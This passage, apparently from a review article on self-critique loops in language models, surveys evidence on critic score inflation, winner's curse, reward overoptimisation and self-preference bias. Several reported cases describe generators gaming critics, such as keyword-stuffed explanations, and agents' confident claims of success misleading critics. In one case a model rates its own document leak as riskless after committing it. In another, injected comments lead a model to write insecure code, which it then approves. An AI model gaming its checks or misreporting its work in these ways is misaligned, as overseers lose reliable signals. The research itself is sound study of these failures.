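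In one example, the reference sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 instead wrote about four rats that used to be non-diabetic but had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, these errors remained, but "At this point" had become "Presently" and "added" had become "elaborated". The human score was −11 for both versions, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0, a perfect mark.

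On the concept task, revision raised the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every concept from about 2 per cent to about 20 per cent by the fifth round. But the model's own estimate rose much faster, and the real gains then levelled off. Overestimates also grew on the mathematics problems.

None of this requires the critic to lower its standard. In every round it received the current answer under the same instructions and with the same weights, so it judged in a nearly fresh context. The part of any score rise that comes from a shifting standard should therefore be near zero. The text changed between rounds, and Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the critic scored it higher than the previous version. Under this rule, the score of the accepted version can only go up, even if the revisions differ only by luck.

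Their own data include a test of selection without revision. Three open models each wrote several translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. The table shows how the models' bias grew with the number of candidates.

| Model | One candidate | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Mixtral | 12.4 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.75 | 19.8 | 20.9 |

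A ten-round loop offers about as many chances as the middle column, where selection alone added between 0.6 and 11 points. In the loop, GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 points and Gemini's by 8. Selection could explain much of that growth, but the test did not include either model, so the share due to selection is unknown.

A selection rule favours text that suits the critic's fixed tastes, as well as text that scores well by luck. Xu and colleagues found signs of such a taste. They took 100 translations from a separate system and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword them in their own style without trying to improve them. Quality fell on the automatic metric, but all three models overrated the reworded versions more than the originals. In the main experiment, another automatic measure showed steady gains in fluency and ease of understanding over the rounds. The critics may have counted these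 real improvements as accuracy.

The models could translate better than they did with self-critique. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with comments from a system that could see the reference translation, quality rose for all three models. In the diabetes example, GPT-4 got the mice, their age and their recovery right within two revisions, although the comments identified errors without correcting them. The larger versions of LLaMA2 also had less bias, and the bias of the largest levelled off after the fifth round.

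### When the text stops changing

A loop can also settle because the generator runs out of changes to make. Two studies measured this with edit distance (the number of small edits needed to turn one version of a text into the next) divided by the text's length.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times, with no critic and no score. At the setting that makes word choice least random, the first revision changed about 6 per cent of the text and the last 0.03 per cent. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the model's default setting, the average change followed this curve, with t = 0 for the first revision:

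Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Above a floor of 0.7 per cent, each revision thus changed about 40 per cent as much as the one before. Wu and colleagues call this textual relaxation, meaning that the text moves quickly towards a form the model prefers and then stays near it. Their prompt encouraged this by telling the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be.

The settled abstracts were not necessarily worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as an outside judge, preferred the tenth version of all ten abstracts it compared. Its average clarity score rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the originals to 4.7 after one revision and 5.0 at the end. Its scores for conciseness and scientific style also rose, from 4.2 and 4.1 after the first revision to 5 for the final versions, even though the later edits were mostly tiny. No human readers checked whether those edits justified the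 higher scores.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested three smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In runs without outside information, the average change fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The fall ranged from 37 per cent for Gemini to 84 per cent for Claude. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or slipped, so the models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones.

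In other runs, DeVilling added a single outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a fact check. The text then changed 28 per cent more in round four than in round two. DeVilling takes this as evidence that self-correction needs contact with something outside the model. However, the figure measures how much the text changed, not whether it became more correct, and new information changes a text almost automatically. DeVilling also told the models not to add new information in the ordinary rounds, which would have limited their changes. Three small models and 144 runs are too few to establish the structural limit on self-correction that DeVilling proposes.

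Neither study tracked the scores of a critic inside the loop, but their measurements suggest a way to check such scores. If a text has almost stopped changing by the fourth round, a steady rise in its score after that probably comes from chance or a change in the critic's standard rather than from the text. A loop may also end because the generator has no more changes to make, whatever the critic's standard.

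### Newer models

There are few replications on current models. The newer experiments measure whether revision improves answers, but none includes all three scorers that Pan and colleagues compared.

The largest human evaluation shows that revision can improve quality. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models translate literary texts and revise them for up to four rounds. Annotators from professional translation firms assessed more than a million translated words from four of the models. When the models were simply told to improve the translation, the overall human score rose for all four, including by 5.6 points out of 100 for GPT-5.2 and 12.2 for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Xu and colleagues' finding that human scores stayed flat for Yoruba therefore does not hold in general.

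The weak point was accuracy, on which GPT-5.2 lost 1.2 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.6, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 3. The small losses are uncertain. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's first and revised translations, professional translators preferred the revision for accuracy in 50 per cent of passages and the first version in 16 per cent. Nearly all of that advantage was in Spanish, where they preferred the revision in 37 of the 40 passages that were not ties, compared with 14 of 27 in German.

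Tan and colleagues also measured the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to each version. Revision made the text more probable as prose in the target language, but less probable as a translation of the source. This fits the earlier finding that models shift text towards their own preferred style. A critic with the same preferences could therefore approve of a revision for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

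Outside translation, the gains have been smaller. In *RefineBench* (2025), models revised their answers over several turns, and a fixed checklist determined whether each answer was complete. Most models lost up to 2.5 percentage points, and the proprietary reasoning models gained no more than 2.6. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3 per cent. When the researchers told the models what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3 per cent by the third turn. During training, the gap between the critic's scores and the quality of the answers can grow much wider. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the share of a small model's mathematics answers that its critic passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

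*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to those of 2024. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML. The same model then scored each version, listed its errors and revised the table, seven times in all. A fixed formula measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and barely changed on 272 tables from a more varied collection.

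The critic's scores were a poor guide to which version to keep. On the financial tables, keeping the version the critic scored highest gave worse results on average than keeping the first attempt. On the other collection, this rule achieved at most 28 per cent of the improvement that always choosing the best version would have brought. On the financial tables, the critic gave both versions the same score in 49 per cent of the pairs whose versions differed. When it scored the same table three times, all three scores matched only 69 per cent of the time.

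The critic's standard was wrong from the start, which caused some of the damage. In two of Kim's examples, the first attempt correctly put a section label in an ordinary cell. The critic flagged this as an error, and the generator turned the label into a merged heading across the full width of the table. The critic had no correct table to consult, so it applied formatting conventions it had learned elsewhere. But repeated rewriting was enough to lower quality by itself. Kim also ran 99 financial tables without the critic's comments, and quality fell by the same amount, so the comments were not the main cause of the decline.

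The average decline did not recur in later runs without the critic's comments, so its size is uncertain. Kim's critic also saw only the latest version of each table, so it could not accumulate the context that seems to have swayed GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. No published replication appears to have tested whether a current model's critic still gives higher scores than a copy with fresh context after several shared rounds.

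## Can scores rise although the critic has not changed?

A critic can seem to have lowered its standard even though it applies the same one in every round. Scores can rise by luck, because the tasks left in the loop have changed, or because the generator has learned what the critic rewards.

### Repeated attempts

As in the earlier example of an essay that passes by luck, a bad answer that passes each independent reading with probability f will pass at least once in k rounds with probability

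1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on critics used in training, cites a language-model critic that passed 33.6 per cent of wrong solutions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At that rate, a wrong solution has an 87 per cent chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Another critic, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2 per cent of artificially corrupted answers but also rejected 39 per cent of correct ones. At its 2 per cent rate, the chance of a corrupted answer passing at least once in five rounds is about 10 per cent.

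Readings of the same answer are rarely independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each answer, with some answers in a blind spot where the critic nearly always passes them. If a critic always passes one bad answer in five and never passes the others, only 20 per cent of bad answers pass at least one of five readings. The formula for independent readings, 1 − (1 − f)^n, gives 67 per cent for the same average false acceptance rate, f. When f is an average across answers, the formula gives an upper limit.

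The tasks that remain in the loop also change. Suppose a loop starts with 1,000 tasks, half of them solvable. Attempts at the solvable tasks are right half the time, and attempts at the others are always wrong. The critic passes right answers with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.2. A task leaves the loop once the critic passes an answer to it.

| Round | Tasks still open | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
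|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 225 | 150 | 60% |
| 2 | 625 | 101 | 103 | 50% |
| 3 | 421 | 46 | 74 | 38% |
| 4 | 302 | 21 | 56 | 27% |
| 5 | 225 | 9 | 43 | 18% |

The critic passed 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones in every round. But as solvable tasks left the pool, their share of the open tasks fell from half in round one to 9 per cent in round five. Someone who checked only the accepted answers might therefore wrongly conclude that the critic had become careless by round five.

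Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern when the critic was a fixed set of unit tests, so its standard could not have dropped. Models wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, until one passed the tests that come with it. A much larger set of tests then checked whether the program was correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

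The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model much like the worked example. The values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B imply that 84 per cent of programs accepted at the first attempt are correct, compared with 58 per cent of those accepted at the second and 42 per cent at the third.

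The weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often. Accepted answers can therefore get worse when the generator changes, even if the critic stays the same. The decline may be slower in a self-critique loop, since the generator revises using comments instead of starting again, and good comments can make a hard task solvable.

Requiring an answer to pass more than once reduces these errors. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the chance that a loop which retries until something passes will accept a wrong answer:

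q = b / (a + b)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is right and passes, and b is the probability that it is wrong and passes. For the solvable tasks above, q is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18 per cent. If each answer must pass two independent checks, q falls to 5 per cent, and the average number of attempts rises from 1.8 to 2.4. On an unsolvable task every accepted answer is still wrong, but the second check lowers the chance of accepting one within five rounds from 67 to 18 per cent.

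A second check helps less if the critic has blind spots. If half of the critic's 20 per cent error rate came from wrong answers it always passes, a second check would cut the rate to 11 per cent rather than 4.

### Keeping the best-scored version

Many loops, including Xu and colleagues' loop, keep whichever draft has scored highest so far. Suppose ten drafts are each worth 7 points, and the critic's scores vary around this value with a standard deviation of half a point. If the variation follows a normal curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the reported score will average about 7.8. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations after two drafts, 0.85 after three and 1.16 after five. A plot of the best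 score so far therefore looks like fast learning that levels off, even if the drafts have not improved.

If the drafts do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. For scores made up of true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that amounts to

expected real lead = measured lead × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(noise))

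where V is the variance among the drafts. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the lead is real.

In practice, real improvement may account for only a small share of the rise in scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a critic choose the best of four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The critic achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, which are what a loop compares, the correlation was 0.27, and the critic gave both replies the same score in 67 per cent of pairs. In a test with two replies per prompt, asking the critic to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from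 21 to 61 per cent.

In the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a fixed rule marked every answer, so the critic could not have become softer. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, they tried four rewrites on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When the set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

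Scores were most clearly misleading when loops started from an already competent instruction. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but accuracy on the unused items fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

A lucky score can also make the critic look stricter, because once a draft wins with one, later drafts have to beat that inflated score. The experiments fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the effect.

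### Fitting the answer to the critic

When the critic scores the same answer again, a score that was high by chance tends to fall, but one inflated by a flaw in the critic stays high because the critic makes the same mistake each time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a company's document-review system. An AI agent flagged faulty contract clauses and gave its reasons, and a critic checked whether those reasons matched a human reviewer's. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score. Because the critic gave a lot of weight to certain legal keywords, the new instructions had the agent begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

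The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The document-review sets that scored reasoning had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single number of cases below 20 can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. But the change is too large to be noise alone, because repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, according to Wahi.

A critic can mark a text as correct even when it contains no answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which the texts were just single symbols or stock openings to a line of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them as correct 80.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and o1 6 per cent.

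Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a generator is optimised harder against a frozen critic, one whose weights stay fixed. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model, a model that scores answers, to stand in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as critics. They then either picked the answer with the highest critic score out of n, or trained the generator to earn high scores. With both methods, the critic's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

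For picking the best of n, the gain in the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the generator originally produced. The constants α and β depend on the critic. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger critics, and critics trained on more data, could withstand more optimisation.

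This fall in true quality distinguishes exploitation from luck. Under the noise formula above, higher-scoring drafts are still better on average, but by less than their scores suggest. So when answers come from the same source and true quality falls as scores rise, such noise can't be the whole explanation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how much optimising against a critic can improve quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they trained critics on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The greatest gain they could achieve grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. A critic thus contains limited information about quality, and once selection has exploited it, further selection brings little gain or does harm.

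Scores can become inflated even without training the generator. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reproduced its inflated scores by having a fixed critic choose among 16 programs per problem and checking its choices against unit tests. Critics given lenient instructions overrated the chosen programs, while those given strict instructions underrated them.

### How to tell these effects from a lowered standard

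The most direct check is the then-test, in which the critic in its current state rescores the first draft. If the standard has fallen, that draft's score should rise. Luck and exploitation do not change that score, apart from random variation. Two more readings of the latest draft help separate the remaining explanations.

| Explanation | First draft, reread by the current critic | Latest draft, reread by the current critic | Latest draft, read by the original critic |
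|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky pass after repeated attempts | Same score | Often fails | Often fails |
| Best score kept | Same score | Score drops | Score drops |
| Answer fitted to the critic | Same score | Score stays high | Score stays high |
| Lowered standard | Score rises | Score stays high | Score drops |

A single lower score from a fresh copy of the critic doesn't show that earlier rounds softened the original critic, because the first score may have been lucky. To separate these causes, the critic has to score the draft again with the same history. The score will stay high if the critic has softened, but will tend to fall if the first score was lucky.

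The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues avoids much of this ambiguity. No easy essays left the pool early, and no rule kept whichever version happened to score highest, so neither effect can explain the gap between GPT-3.5's scores inside the loop and in a fresh context.

The pass rate is easier to check. In the worked example, the share of open tasks that pass falls from 37.5 per cent in round one to 23 per cent in round five, because most of the tasks left are unsolvable. If the rate rises instead, tasks leaving the pool after they pass can't be the main cause, though the answers may have improved.

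Rewording an answer can show whether it has been fitted to the phrasing that the critic scores highly. *Checking the Checkers* describes a generator trained against a model that scored each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43 per cent of the gain in score disappeared. Rewording can also make an argument less clear, so this test works best alongside an outside measure of quality.

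### What this means for a round limit

The right limit on repeated attempts depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. In the worked example, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after one round, because the second accepts slightly more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does half as much harm, three rounds are best. If it does twice as much, the loop shouldn't run at all. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits. When a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if the attempts were free.

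When a loop keeps the draft with the best score, measuring that draft again matters more than setting a low limit on the number of drafts. With more drafts, the best score overstates quality by more, but the extra drafts don't by themselves make the chosen one worse. If most revisions do damage, however, a lucky score can lead the loop to keep a harmful one, so the first draft should remain a candidate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

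When the generator is fitting its answers to the critic, the loop should stop near the peak in true quality, but the critic's scores don't show where that peak is. The formulas from reward-model research don't show how many rounds to run either. They describe choosing among answers or training on scores, whereas a self-critique loop also gives the generator comments that state directly what would satisfy the critic. Wahi allows three attempts after a rejection, partly because each rejection gives the optimiser more information about what this critic will accept. An answer that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only fit the critic better, so Wahi regards the limit as a mitigation and not a solution.

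*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a rule that requires stronger evidence when there are more chances to pass. The rule compares the critic's recent scores with those that wrong answers received at the same round in past runs. It then computes an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer can therefore reach an e-value of 50 at most one time in 50. To keep the risk of a false acceptance below 10 per cent, a loop with one round can require an e-value of 10. If five rounds share the risk equally, each requires 50.

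The guarantee holds no matter how well the generator adapts to the critic within a run. But it requires correctly labelled past runs, and new runs must resemble them. If the generator, critic or type of task changes, the developer would need to collect new labelled runs.

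## Are models more lenient towards their own work?

If the essay critic gives an 8 to an essay worth a 6, it may be lenient towards every essay. The same model wrote the essay, so it may also favour essays in its own style, or rate this one highly because it has just written it.

Separate tests can distinguish these causes. The critic's general leniency is the share of other writers' bad essays that it passes in a new conversation. If it passes a larger share of its own bad essays in a new conversation, and their flaws are no harder to spot, the difference is self-preference. If it passes a still larger share in the conversation where it wrote them, the further difference is self-attribution bias, which Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) define in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

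### Leniency towards any answer

Models are usually much better at accepting good answers than at catching bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge their own and each other's feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Some of the feedback suggested incorrect fixes or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most of the models accepted more than 96 per cent of the comments that humans had labelled valid, but caught fewer than 25 per cent of those labelled invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5 per cent, but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid ones.

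This weakness barely affects overall accuracy because only about 7.5 per cent of the comments were invalid. A critic that passed 96 per cent of valid comments and caught 25 per cent of invalid ones would be right about 91 per cent of the time. One that passed everything would do slightly better, at 92.5 per cent.

A newer and broader test covers computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking and typing in a browser, phone or desktop. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 critics judge whether agents had completed their tasks in 1,019 recorded runs. Human annotators had judged 43 per cent of these runs successful. Each critic received the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had initially disagreed. The table gives percentages for five of the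 critics.

| Critic | Successful runs passed | Failed runs caught | Hard successful runs passed | Hard failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

Overall, the critics made three false acceptances for every wrongful rejection, and the strongest critics made about two. The larger number of failed runs explains only a little of this imbalance, since a critic with the same error rate on failed and successful runs would have made 1.3 false acceptances for every wrongful rejection.

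Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues say it was every critic's most common error, making up at least 48 per cent of each one's mistakes. That minimum can't hold for all 27 critics, because the strictest one rejected 27 per cent of successful runs and accepted 8 per cent of failed ones, so false acceptances of any kind were only about 28 per cent of its errors. The minimum may apply only to the seven critics whose errors the paper breaks down in detail.

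The critics relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and actions, 22.7 per cent of verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5 to 7 per cent, no more than rerunning the critic on the same input. The account is useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it, but relying on it means that a failed run can pass if it ends with a confident claim of success. A generator that returns an essay with the note "I have now added the missing scene" gives its critic a similar account.

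A critic can be lenient on one task and strict on another. When Zhu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on science answers, nearly all its errors came from giving credit for missing elements. On the computer-use runs, it rejected 19 per cent of the successes and accepted 13 per cent of the failures. Its criterion, c, was therefore about −0.9 (permissive) on the first task and about 0.1 (slightly strict) on the second. Leniency can also be concentrated in a few requirements. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

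Smaller models also tend to err towards leniency. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65 per cent of the errors made by the three best small critics were false acceptances. However, on competition mathematics, these critics sometimes rejected correct solutions that used unusual notation.

### How constant leniency ends a loop early

Constant leniency is not drift, but it still determines when the loop stops. Suppose the first draft is bad, the critic always passes good drafts, and it passes bad ones with probability F. When it returns a bad draft, the generator repairs it with probability r. If readings are independent and the loop has no round limit, the chance that it ends with a bad answer is

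F / (F + (1 − F)r)

Suppose r is 0.5. With a critic that catches 25 per cent of bad answers, roughly the upper end for most critics in the student-feedback test, the loop stops after 1.3 readings on average and passes a bad answer 86 per cent of the time. With one that catches 89 per cent, like Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set of computer-use runs, it takes 2.6 readings on average and passes a bad answer 20 per cent of the time. The lenient loop takes half as many readings, but it usually stops before the generator has repaired anything.

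### Preference for the model's own kind of answer

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made self-preference a prominent research question in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested models on news summaries and linked a model's preference for its own summaries to its ability to recognise them. However, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that early tests did not compare a model's preferences with the true quality of the answers. A model's preference for its own summaries is justified if they are better than the other models' summaries.

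Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate deserved self-preference from bias. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the subject.

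Much of the preference was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions. Both results are possible because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one.

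A self-critique loop depends more on how the critic judges its own wrong answers, because those are the ones it has to catch. But an 86 per cent rate doesn't prove that the model judged the answers differently because it wrote them. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, and would then misjudge wrong answers no matter who wrote them.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the critic's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as how much more likely the critic was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one than to choose the substitute. They reran four earlier experiments with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control removed 89.6 per cent of the self-preference measured without it.

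The remaining effect was mostly in larger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 per cent chance of winning, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. In the rerun of the 2024 news-summary experiment, the effect reversed: GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for inferior ones by other models. That result is based on 163 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior.

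In these experiments, critics chose between two answers, whereas a critic in a loop more often checks one answer against a list of criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the second format with 12 models as both generators and critics. For programming problems, each criterion was a hidden test, and the critic judged whether the program would pass it. The table shows how often six of the critics wrongly predicted a pass.

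| Critic | Failed tests of its own programs marked as passed | Failed tests of other developers' models marked as passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

A model's general leniency didn't determine whether it favoured its own programs. Gemma was very lenient but didn't favour its own, while GPT-5 was strict with other models' programs and much more lenient with its own. Llama 4 Maverick was lenient with all programs and even more so with its own.

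How hard the failures were to spot explains part of GPT-5's gap, but probably not all of it. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, and GPT-5's programs passed 94 per cent of the tests, so the failures that remained may have been unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 critics judged them. In four of the five groups that contained failures by GPT-5, it was still 7 to 15 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of other developers' models. In the remaining group, the easiest to judge, it overlooked none of its own. On 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was 5.5.

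The rest may come from GPT-5 repeating its misreading of a problem when it checked the program, rather than from a liking for its own style. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own solutions and more useful for checking those of other model families.

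Models may also be more lenient when they recognise their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. When the models recognised their own work, they overlooked its failures 1.88 times as often as those in other developers' work. When they didn't recognise it, the ratio was 0.72. This is only a correlation, and recognition may not cause the leniency, because the programs a model recognises may also be those that best match its reasoning.

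A separate model from the same developer may not be independent enough to avoid this leniency. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to overlook failures by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as failures by other developers' models.

The bias was much smaller on simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. On these, GPT-5 missed 22 per cent of its own failures and 15 per cent of failures by other developers' models, but it had only 32 failures of its own, too few to establish a difference.

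Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction in the ratio when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simple instructions. Both models still became slightly or clearly more accurate overall as effort rose from its lowest or default setting.

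### Judging work the model has just produced

Khullar and colleagues kept the work the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation to isolate self-attribution bias. They studied ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In one experiment, models wrote patches (changes to code) for reported problems in real software projects, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. The models then rated each patch for correctness.

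In the baseline condition, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appeared as the model's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it within one reply.

The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

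| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| After its own previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

These figures are for a single model, not an average over ten, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Every model showed some self-attribution bias, but not in every setting.

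Adding a point to every patch's rating would leave AUROC unchanged, because the patches would stay in the same order. But the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. The scale's upper limit may explain some of the difference, since a working patch already rated 9 has little room to rise. Whatever the cause, the critic became worse at telling faulty patches from working ones, as well as more lenient.

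Other experiments tested whether models would approve unsafe work. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of code files, and kept the patches where the model obeyed. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked after leaking it itself. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

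Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. In new conversations, the average risk rating typically moved by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, named another model or gave no author. Placing a patch in the model's own turn had much less effect if another model had written it. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work and the conversation presented it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers, but they did not identify the mechanism.

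Here too, a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated insecure code. The researchers ran this test on only one model.

The previous-turn condition matches a loop in which the model is asked "Is this correct?" in the same conversation where it wrote its draft. It also resembles Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, in which GPT-3.5 gave higher scores inside the loop than in a fresh context. Tsui's self-correction blind spot comes from a similar change of position, but it concerns whether a model corrects an error rather than how it scores one. Khullar and colleagues mostly studied one action followed by one rating, so their results don't show whether the bias grows over many rounds.

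### A test in which authors accepted corrections

Models do not always defend their own work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) collected 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as an instruction to write in capitals or include a certain word. For each draft, they found an edit that a program confirmed fixed the fault without breaking any other instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family did so in a new one.

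The authors rejected 15.3 per cent of these good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more). In 38 of their 39 rejections, the authors objected to the edit itself, for example because it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. They expressed a preference for the original in only one.

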